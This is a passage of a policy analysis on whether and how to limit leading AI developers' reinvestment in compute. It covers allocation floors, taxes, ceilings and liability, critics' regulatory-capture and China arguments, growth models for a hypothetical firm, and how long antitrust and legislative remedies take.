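Better methods can accumulate too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised this problem about limits on pretraining, because developers could spend a slowdown finding better ways to train models. The AI Futures Project notes that human engineers would continue to make models cheaper to run even under a complete pause on training. New methods multiply the effect of the stored chips. If research compute tripled when a rule ended and each chip had become twice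 as useful, the developer could do six times as much.

The AI Futures Project's most drastic remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction" between countries. A country that abandoned the agreement could expect to lose its chips, so it would gain little by hoarding them. The group considers this remedy less important for a domestic rule.

A milder remedy is to tighten the limits as the stock of chips grows. The group wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the floors. To hold the developer in the table at 200,000 research chips while its stock quadrupled, the government would have to cut the permitted share from 20% to 5%. A 5% share is smaller than the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve, so auditors might not be able to confirm that the developer had complied. The developer would also have even more chips that it could switch to research.

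Governments could instead have data centres modified so that their chips could only run finished models. The AI Futures Project suggests this mainly to make an international agreement easier to verify. The modifications would also delay a return to research if they were hard to reverse. Phasing the rule out gradually would delay it too, but only if the rule ended as planned, not because a country had withdrawn.

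### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no government requires an allocation floor, a waiting period or a limit based on text prediction. The only waiting period is a 14-day one that Anthropic adopted voluntarily and can drop. Anthropic also voluntarily delayed its next training run, and Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. The company has begun working with the independent evaluators it promised to admit.

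Other developers have made more general promises. According to a statement by Altman, they agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices. He hopes that discussion of perplexity will contribute to them, but OpenAI hasn't yet committed to a number. Amodei wants Congress to put a waiting period into law and let the states go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

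## The case against limiting reinvestment

Opponents think that these limits would raise prices, protect established companies and help China, and that markets already achieve much of what the limits are meant to achieve. One of the most influential opponents is David Sacks, an AI investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

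### More chips and lower prices

A developer that buys more chips can serve more people, and competition between developers then brings prices down. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks expects startups to build specialised products on top of large general models, and that he doesn't think a single superintelligence will capture all the value. On this view, a limit on the leading developer's chips also holds back the startups that rent its models.

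An industry-wide limit could make developers richer at their customers' expense. If a rule forced every developer to sell 10% less computing, and prices rose by 20% as customers competed for what remained, the hypothetical firm with $140 billion of revenue would take in $151 billion. If prices rose by only 5%, its revenue would fall to $132 billion. The 20% rise is plausible while customers want more computing than developers can supply.

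This is a good argument against chip taxes, compute ceilings and halts on building data centres. It is weaker against a rule that moves chips from research to customers, since such a rule would immediately increase the supply of AI services. But research makes models cheaper to run, so customers would lose some later price cuts.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). The following March he said that Anthropic wanted to make companies get Washington's permission to release new models or to sell chips anywhere in the world, according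 to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

After Amodei published his November proposals, Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models. But he said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The columnist Erick Erickson developed the charge further in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and he says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the piece. He compares AI regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. He argues that an audit is a fixed cost, while liability for harm grows with what a product does. He therefore finds it telling that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but did not mention product liability. He also expects the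 government's expert advisers to come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund.

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a startup with $40 million in annual revenue, 4% at a company with $500 million, and about 0.03% at Anthropic.

Clark answers that simple rules can include thresholds that protect startups, The Decoder reported. California's SB 53 already has such a threshold for its heavier duties. This removes most of the burden on startups, though a company just above the threshold still spends a larger share of its revenue on compliance than Anthropic does. It also leaves a gap for smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen point out have long worried safety advocates, especially models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

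Some limits would hurt newcomers even if compliance cost nothing. The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring developers to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers. A developer that hasn't released a model has no customers, so it couldn't comply. Without an exemption, the rule would keep new developers out of the market.

Amodei has since answered Erickson's point about liability. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in his November essay that following the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. The concern about who does the auditing remains. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei named, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

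Albergotti, who has covered the industry for many years, thinks Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the risks. But a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it, and Sacks has a financial interest in AI too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts a developer that wants to help set the rules, but unlike Sacks, he thinks leaving a few companies to race without restraint is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He also objects to the industry regulating itself.

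If Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the rules would slow the leader's competitors and leave the leader free to buy chips. People who want to slow the leader should take his charge seriously, even if they don't object to regulation in general.

### Would limits hand the lead to China?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). It also cost roughly 40% less. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals to require approval of models before release. He warned that the rest of the world would not follow America's rules.

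China is much further behind in computing power than in model quality. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China |
| AI compute that Huawei makes in 2026, compared with Nvidia | Less than 4% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, compared with the world's largest | 7% |
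| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's compute |
| AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic combined | About 10% |

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The revenue figure suggests Chinese developers have far less AI income to reinvest, though a large parent company or the state could make up some of the difference.

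Huawei is unlikely to close the gap in chips soon. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, a component that AI chips need, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce about 99 times as much compute as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

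Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" and put the lead of Anthropic's best model at 2.7% in March, Business Today (2026) reported. The two findings are compatible, because a developer can need several months to gain a few percent on a test.

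China is only months behind, which is surprising given how few chips it has. If better methods double the value of compute every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, they would take about two years to make up for a sevenfold shortage. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on fewer models, and they also learn from American models.

In reply to the China argument, the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese developers depend on learning from American ones. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and from algorithms that Americans discovered. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The group also thinks that American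 companies are currently too easy to steal from, so racing ahead could give China the most dangerous models soon after they are built. If American developers used a slowdown to improve security, America could end up with a larger lead.

This reply is fairly convincing for a short slowdown, since the United States could speed up again if China drew close, but less convincing for a limit that lasts for years. Kimi K3's results also suggest that Chinese developers can sometimes move ahead rather than just follow. But the race may be less symmetrical than Sacks suggests. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, the China specialist Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chinese companies may have other ambitions.

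Chip exports could affect the American lead more than a mild limit on reinvestment at home. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Someone who opposes domestic limits because of China therefore has good reason to support export controls. Sacks's objection to requiring permission for chip sales anywhere in the world is in tension with his warning about losing the race.

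### Do markets already restrain the leader?

Sacks argues that market pressure already disciplines AI developers. Chip makers could apply that pressure by charging high prices, investors by withholding money, and competitors by taking customers.

Chip makers take a large part of what developers spend. By Xinhua's figures, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, and 56% of it was profit. If Nvidia made no profit, the same money would buy more than twice as many chips, if factories could make them. For a developer that relies on Nvidia, that profit is a far heavier burden than the 3% revenue tax in Casar's bill.

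Nvidia's prices burden most of the industry, not just the leader. Alphabet avoids much of this burden by designing its own chips, which Anthropic can rent. Nvidia also invests some of the money it earns back in developers, including through Anthropic's private share sale. If competing chips forced Nvidia to cut its prices, developers could buy more computing power with the same income.

Investors had a good opportunity to restrain developers in autumn 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web, as investors worried about how developers would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

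Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest initial public offering on record two weeks after the November 5 fall. It had recently reported an operating loss, after what Karpf described as two consecutive profitable quarters. The shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. OpenAI was still trying to close its much smaller funding round in December. The slump therefore seems to have done little to restrain the developer with the strongest models, though it may have made it harder for others to raise money.

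A slump could even help a leader that has plenty of cash. If competitors ran short of money and rental prices fell by a fifth, Anthropic could save $1 billion of its $5.0 billion quarterly bill for short-term compute, or rent 25% more for the same money.

Investors could still slow Anthropic if they lost confidence in it specifically. A low share price would make new capital more expensive, and landlords and chip lessors would find it harder to borrow against Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic arranges compute so far ahead that a cut in its orders in November 2026 would mostly affect its supply in late 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say that the slump had no effect.

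Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This short lag limits how long a leader can charge high prices for any one model. Anthropic's recent price cuts and discounts cost it the equivalent of 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

A developer that fears losing its customers has more reason to buy chips and train a better model, so competition can reduce the leader's profit while increasing its spending. Competitors have also had less success catching up on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

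These market pressures limit wasteful spending more effectively than they limit the speed of AI progress. Investors withdraw when they expect poor returns, but a developer whose AI had begun to do most of its research might offer exceptionally good ones. Investors would then be least likely to hold the developer back when people who fear rapid progress most wanted them to.

### What opponents would accept instead

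Sacks does not object to developers slowing down voluntarily. He told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He refused to support either an antitrust waiver, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability.

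A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, but an agreement with its competitors to slow down together could break antitrust law. In September, developers signed a White House accord that avoided legislation by relying on them to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Product liability has more force. Under the European Union's new rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If claims cost the hypothetical firm $2.8 billion, or 2% of its $140 billion revenue, it could buy about 3% fewer chips. A more dangerous product would cost the firm more, so liability gives it a reason to invest in safety without requiring it to ask an official for permission.

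Liability works badly for very large disasters. A company that can pay at most $250 billion has no financial reason to worry about the remaining $750 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, and no court can compensate people after a permanent loss of human control. Liability also has little effect on a model that a developer uses only for its own research, unless the model escapes or harms someone outside the company. For reasons like these, Amodei wants liability and regulation to work together. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic".

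Disclosure could be easier to agree on. Clark compares it to the labels on food and medicine. Publishing a report also costs much less than keeping outside evaluators on site. Sacks says he wants to address risks in a targeted way, which could include such reports, although he has criticised Anthropic's broader demands for transparency and audits. Disclosure would let a developer keep buying chips and give customers, investors and courts better information about how it uses them.

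## How much each limit would slow a fast-growing leader

We can partly calculate how much these limits would slow the leading developer by using the hypothetical firm that owns $100 billion of chips and earns a pre-tax profit of $78 billion a year. This firm grows more slowly than the real leaders, but its simple figures make it easy to compare the limits on equal terms.

### The growth rule

The firm's stock of chips, measured in dollars, follows this rule:

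next year's chips = this year's chips + reinvested profit + outside money

The rule uses profit because the firm's $98 billion of purchases, minus $20 billion of depreciation, add $78 billion to its stock of chips, which equals its profit. If the firm reinvests all its profit, raises no outside money and keeps earning 78 cents a year on each dollar of chips, its stock grows 78% a year and doubles in about 1.2 years.

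If a charge takes a share *c* of all profit, the growth rate becomes:

78% × (1 − *c*)

A 20% charge on profit reduces growth to 62% a year and lengthens the doubling time to about 1.4 years. A 50% charge reduces growth to 39% a year, but the firm still doubles its chips about every 2.1 years. The differences compound, however, and after five years the firm has 17.9 times its original stock with no charge, 11.3 times with a 20% charge and 5.2 times with a 50% charge.

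The windfall clause has much less effect, because its 20% rate applies only to profit above 1% of gross world product. If gross world product stays at $120 trillion, the firm's profit doesn't reach that level for about five years, by which time its stock of chips is about 18 times larger. Until then it pays at most 1% of part of its profit, which delays its growth by about six days over the five years. After eight years the delay is about three months, but by then the firm's revenue would equal a tenth of gross world product.

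### The limits compared

The table applies the same rule to the other limits. Its last column shows how much longer the firm takes to reach 17.9 times its present stock.

The ceiling in the table is four times the firm's present stock. During the building halt, the firm can replace worn-out chips in its existing data centres but can't add any. The renting firm pays its rent from the same year's sales, so its growth depends on how quickly landlords can supply chips and how quickly customers arrive. For comparison, the table also uses 78% annual growth for this firm.

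| Limit | Yearly growth in chips | Doubling time | Chips after five years (today = 1) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 1.2 years | 17.9 | None |
| Cap on investors' returns | 78% | 1.2 years | 17.9 | None |
| 21% profit tax with expensing | 78% | 1.2 years | 17.9 | None |
| Any charge on profit, for the renting firm | 78% | 1.2 years | 17.9 | None |
| 70% of compute reserved for customers | 78% if revenue is unchanged | 1.2 years | 17.9 | None |
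| Windfall clause | 77% to 78% | 1.2 years | 17.7 | 6 days |
| 3% tax on revenue | 74% | 1.3 years | 15.9 | 3 months |
| One-year building halt, then catching up | 0% for a year, then a rebound | 1.2 years after the rebound | 14.4 | 4 months |
| 10% tax on chips | 69% | 1.3 years | 13.8 | 6 months |
| 20% charge on all profit | 62% | 1.4 years | 11.3 | 11 months |
| 21% profit tax without expensing | 62% | 1.4 years | 11.0 | 1 year |
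| One-year building halt, no catching up | 0% for a year, then 78% | 1.2 years after the halt | 10.0 | 1 year |
| 20% of revenue owed to a partner | 50% | 1.7 years | 7.6 | 2.1 years |
| 50% charge on all profit | 39% | 2.1 years | 5.2 | 3.8 years |
| Ceiling at four times today's chips | 78%, then 0% | 1.2 years until the ceiling | 4.0 | Never gets there |

The return cap and the tax with expensing have no effect because the firm keeps its cash and spends it on chips. The 20% revenue share is the rate OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft.

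The ceiling doesn't limit growth for the first 2.4 years, and then stops it completely. If the ceiling were ten times today's stock of computing power, the firm wouldn't reach it for four years. A ceiling on individual training runs, such as Aguirre's, would not limit the stock.

A one-year halt can delay the firm by much less than a year. The firm still earns $78 billion in profit during the halt, and if it can spend that money as soon as the halt ends, its stock of computing power grows from $100 billion to $256 billion in a single year. Without the halt, it would have had $317 billion by then. Growing that quickly would depend on having sites, power and chips ready when the halt ends.

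The allocation floor reduces research without slowing chip purchases. Suppose the firm currently uses 64% of its chips to improve its models, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and the floor leaves at most 30% for this. At 78% annual growth, the firm needs 16 months to regain its present research compute. Under the AI Futures Project's full plan, which leaves only 5%, it needs 4.4 years. But selling more compute could speed up the firm's growth. If revenue rose to $188 billion, as in an earlier example, its stock of computing power would grow 126% in the first year.

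### Investors' money weakens charges on profit

The real leaders are growing much faster than the hypothetical firm. Anthropic's spending on compute has been increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. At fourfold growth, the hypothetical firm would take 25 months to reach the stock of computing power it would otherwise reach in five years.

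To quadruple its chips in a year, the leader would need to add $300 billion worth, of which only $78 billion could come from its own profit. A 20% charge on profit would take $15.6 billion of that $78 billion. If investors still supplied the other $222 billion, the leader's stock of chips would grow 3.84-fold instead of fourfold, and its doubling time would rise from 6.0 months to 6.2. A charge on profit therefore slows a firm least when investors fund most of its growth, unless the charge deters them from investing. It might, since they are paying for a share of future profits.

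A firm that normally funds itself could also borrow to cover the charge. If the hypothetical firm borrowed at 9%, the interest rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, to pay a 20% charge each year and keep growing at 78%, it would owe about $370 billion after five years and own $1.8 trillion of chips. Lenders might well accept a debt of about a fifth of the chips' value while the firm was growing, though they would worry more if revenue looked likely to fall.

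### Falling revenue and scarce chips

The calculations so far assume that each dollar of chips earns the same amount however many the firm buys. If revenue per dollar of chips instead fell by 10% a year, the stock after five years would be 10.4 times its original size, smaller than it would be under a 20% charge on all profit. Ordinary price competition could therefore slow the firm more than most of the taxes under discussion.

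*Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can make each developer's revenue rise more slowly as both expand, which makes energy costs matter more. A tax that a rich monopolist could ignore might therefore affect a company in a price war. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that exponential growth in compute will last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify its cost.

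The evidence on revenue is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But customers keep finding new uses for AI. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens was growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times. While that continues, a developer can cut its price per token and still earn a good return on its chips, because each chip produces more tokens than before.

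When demand is strong, there may not be enough chips to buy. Suppose the hypothetical firm has $98 billion to spend but can obtain only $50 billion of chips, so its stock of chips grows 30%. A 20% charge on profit would leave it with $82.4 billion, still more than it can spend on chips, so the charge wouldn't reduce how many it buys. If every developer paid the charge and the supply of chips were fixed, the charge would probably mainly lower chip prices. Nvidia would bear much of the cost, and the developers would end up with about as many chips as before.

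Supply has been growing quickly too. The world's total AI computing capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown somewhat more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

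Some of this growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, if the hypothetical firm spends 78% more on chips each year, the number of operations it can perform eventually grows about 130% a year. Unlike a ceiling on operations, a ceiling on spending would still let the firm gain from better chips.

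Today's leaders cannot grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the total. For the total to quadruple each year instead, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

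### A smaller leader can still have the same lead

A limit that slows the leader's growth does not necessarily end its lead. Suppose the hypothetical firm has one rival, with $50 billion of chips, and both can grow 78% a year.

| Rule | Leader's chips after five years | Rival's chips after five years | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1,787 billion | $893 billion | 67% |
| 50% charge on both firms' profit | $519 billion | $259 billion | 67% |
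| 50% charge on the leader's profit only | $519 billion | $893 billion | 37% |
| Ceiling of $400 billion for each firm | $400 billion | $400 billion | 50% |

Charging both firms at the same rate reduces their total computing power by 71% but leaves the leader exactly as far ahead. That would satisfy someone who wants more time to make AI safe, but not someone who fears a single dominant company. Charging only the leader lets the rival overtake it in 2.8 years, but the total is then much larger than when both pay. The common ceiling limits the total and also removes the lead, because the rival reaches the ceiling 1.2 years after the leader does.

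Kumar and Manning describe a forecast in which, each year, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold and a leading developer's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so the leader's own compute grows about 3.4-fold. A rule that affected only the leader could cut its growth to 2.25-fold by holding its share constant. To slow the leader further without reducing its share, a rule would have to slow the whole industry.

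The result for equal charges depends on growth being exponential, meaning that large and small firms grow at the same percentage rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth is faster than exponential, because AI does the work that produces more AI. It uses this equation for an economy that starts at size *Y*₀:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

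Here *t* is time and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. A larger economy grows by a higher percentage, so its lead keeps widening.

The same equation can describe two AI developers. If the leader starts at size 2, the rival at size 1, and *k* is 0.1 a year, the leader is six times as large as the rival after four years. If a limit halves *k* for both, the leader is only 2.7 times as large. An equal limit can preserve competition when a developer's growth rate rises with its size, even though it leaves shares unchanged in the simpler model. Halving *k* only makes everything take twice as long, so this benefit wouldn't last unless the limit did.

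Forethought also considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months. To pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, its capital would have to double every month. The hypothetical firm would need nearly 11 years for the same nine doublings, or 19 years under a 50% charge on profit. At today's speeds, its rivals would have plenty of time to respond. A modest limit would matter much more if doubling times fell to months, because even a short delay could last longer than the leader's monopoly.

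### Better methods under a hardware ceiling

A developer under a hardware cap can still make better use of the chips it has. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thinks AI progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

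Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined many tests into one scale and found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction, based on the models that used the least compute to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. That range includes improvements made after pretraining.

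The table applies these rates to a developer whose number of chips stays fixed while its methods keep improving at the same speed. The last column compares this developer with one that also adds 78% more chips each year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Equivalent increase in compute after two years without new chips | Time to match an unrestricted developer's 12-month gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 6 times | 19 months |
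| 3 times | 9 times | 18 months |
| 6 times | 36 times | 16 months |
| 16 times | 256 times | 14 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 14 months |

If methods improve sixfold a year, freezing the hypothetical firm's chips delays it by only four months in every 16. The freeze would slow a real leader more. A developer with frozen chips would need 21 months to match the progress that a competitor quadrupling its chips every year makes in 12.

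The highest rates probably don't apply to the leader. MIRI's figures measure how few resources developers need to match what others have already achieved, and a leader at the ceiling would have nobody to copy.

A more serious doubt is that methods may improve more slowly without new chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If the model is right, a ceiling is much more effective than the table suggests. But the model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, which is what many supporters of a ceiling fear most.

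Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines that possibility using a ratio called *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Once AI has automated research, if *r* is above 1, each improvement helps produce the next one quickly enough for progress to accelerate without new hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

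Some methods help more in larger training runs, so past progress may overstate what a developer could achieve under a ceiling on computing power. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and a better one the next year with 3 × 10^25. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tests both sets of methods at 10^25 FLOP, the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that the real correction is also small, and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

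A ceiling on operations per second can also fail to limit gains from better chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents increased 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity increased 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of raw compute therefore rose by about 77%. A developer at the ceiling might make a similar gain by replacing old chips with new ones that move data faster. This gain would be almost as much extra output as the hypothetical firm gets from a year of unrestricted growth.

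Better efficiency would weaken an allocation floor too. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI with 6% of its compute. The 5% that the group's later plan leaves for capabilities research would be enough for over 800,000 copies. Running that many would leave no compute for experiments, so the floor would still slow research, but the company wouldn't be short of researchers.

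### How published models treat reinvestment

The hypothetical firm can spend only what it has already earned. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, people expect AI to automate most work eventually, so they move money from other investments into chips, factories and data centres long before AI earns much. Investment in compute in the model may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. The hypothetical firm would take more than eight years to reach that amount from its own income.

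A limit based on AI profits would do little to slow investment that comes mostly from elsewhere in the economy. A ceiling on compute or a tax on chips would still apply. Doubts about AI's future could also reduce investment. *GATE* has an optional setting for these doubts, along with costs that rise when people try to build computing capacity too quickly.

Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions. With its default settings, the model immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. That is about 20 times the industry's actual capital spending, and Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic. The model also assumes that a single planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of a typical household, so it can show how a limit might affect the world's total compute, but not whether one company would lose its lead.

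AI 2027's forecast is closer to real developers' experience. It expected a leading company's revenue and costs to each grow about threefold a year through 2027, and its data centres to use around 10 gigawatts by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts a similar "low double-digit" number for 2027. A company that triples each year doubles in under eight months, so the 11-month delay that a charge caused the hypothetical firm over five years could easily fall within ordinary forecasting error.

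*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) questions whether faster growth in compute gives a developer a lasting advantage. In the paper's model, each further increase in training compute improves text prediction by less, so even a company that scales up exponentially faster than others eventually has only slightly more capable models. If this is right, limits on compute would do little to change who has the best AI in the long run, and people who fear domination by one company would have less reason to worry about the leader's reinvestment.

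Their result depends on how a small improvement in prediction affects what a model can do, and on what the leader does with its extra chips. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. If those copies do research or serve customers, the company may stay well ahead of a competitor whose individual models are almost as good.

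## Whether limits would come in time and last

If the hypothetical firm doubles its chips every 1.2 years, it will have about 18 times as many in five years. Governments have often taken that long to act against large companies. Many of the limits they imposed were later weakened or dropped, though a few lasted for decades.

### How long courts and legislatures take

The table covers three American competition cases and one law. The last column shows how much the hypothetical firm's stock of chips would grow over the same period.

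| Measure | Start | Main steps | End | Time | Growth in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Microsoft | Complaint, May 1998 | Judge orders a break-up, June 2000; appeals court reverses it, June 2001; settlement, November 2001 | Court approves the remedy, November 2002 | 4.5 years | 13 times |
| US v. Google (search) | Complaint, October 2020 | Trial, September 2023; judge rules against Google, August 2024 | Remedy decision, September 2025 | 4.9 years | 17 times |
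| FTC v. Meta | Complaint, December 2020 | Judge dismisses it, June 2021; FTC refiles, August 2021; trial, April 2025 | FTC loses, November 2025 | 4.9 years | 17 times |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Political agreement, December 2023; in force, August 2024; duties begin, August 2025 | Power to fine begins, August 2026 | 5.3 years | 21 times |

The dates for the AI Act come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

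Delay can also make a remedy pointless. Microsoft illegally tried to keep Netscape's browser out of the market, but by the time the court approved the remedy, Netscape had lost most of its users. The FTC accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, but the judge required proof that Meta still had a monopoly in 2025. By then TikTok and YouTube were taking much of its users' time.

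Some companies change their behaviour before anyone can punish them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models before the Commission had the power to fine them, as Christoph notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). But the code mostly involves tests and paperwork, and a developer would have less reason to comply early with a rule that stopped it from buying chips.

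A new American law could take as long as the European one. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August plan estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, including one or two years for an agency to write it. The hypothetical firm's stock of chips would grow between 10-fold and 32-fold in that time. Another reader replied that Congress can pass a bill within days in an emergency. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting became law eight months after Enron went bankrupt.

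These laws followed highly visible disasters. Supporters of limits on compute want them before a disaster, so the slower estimate is probably the better guide unless a serious accident comes first. Writing the numerical limit into the law itself could still save a year or two, because no agency would have to draft a rule.

### Merger reviews and interim orders

Merger law is faster because companies have to wait to complete a deal while the government investigates. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal about ten weeks later. But American merger law doesn't require advance notice for buying non-voting shares, or for buying goods in the ordinary course of business, which would normally include chips. So a developer that grows by buying chips rather than companies rarely needs approval.

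Courts and regulators can also issue interim orders while a case continues. In June 2019 the European Commission opened an investigation into Broadcom's exclusive contracts for television and modem chips, and less than four months later it ordered the company to stop enforcing them. The hypothetical firm would grow by about a fifth in that time. The Commission hadn't used this power for 18 years, and to use it, it had to show an apparent violation and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

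Interim orders are also easier to overturn. In December 1997, seven weeks after the US Justice Department went to court, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows. An appeals court threw out the order in June 1998, partly because the judge had not given Microsoft proper warning.

### What a president could do in an emergency

The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the US government could already require developers to slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time. The reader who estimated four to six years replied that no existing law allows this. A president would most likely try the Defense Production Act of 1950 or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA).

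Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. It also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market.

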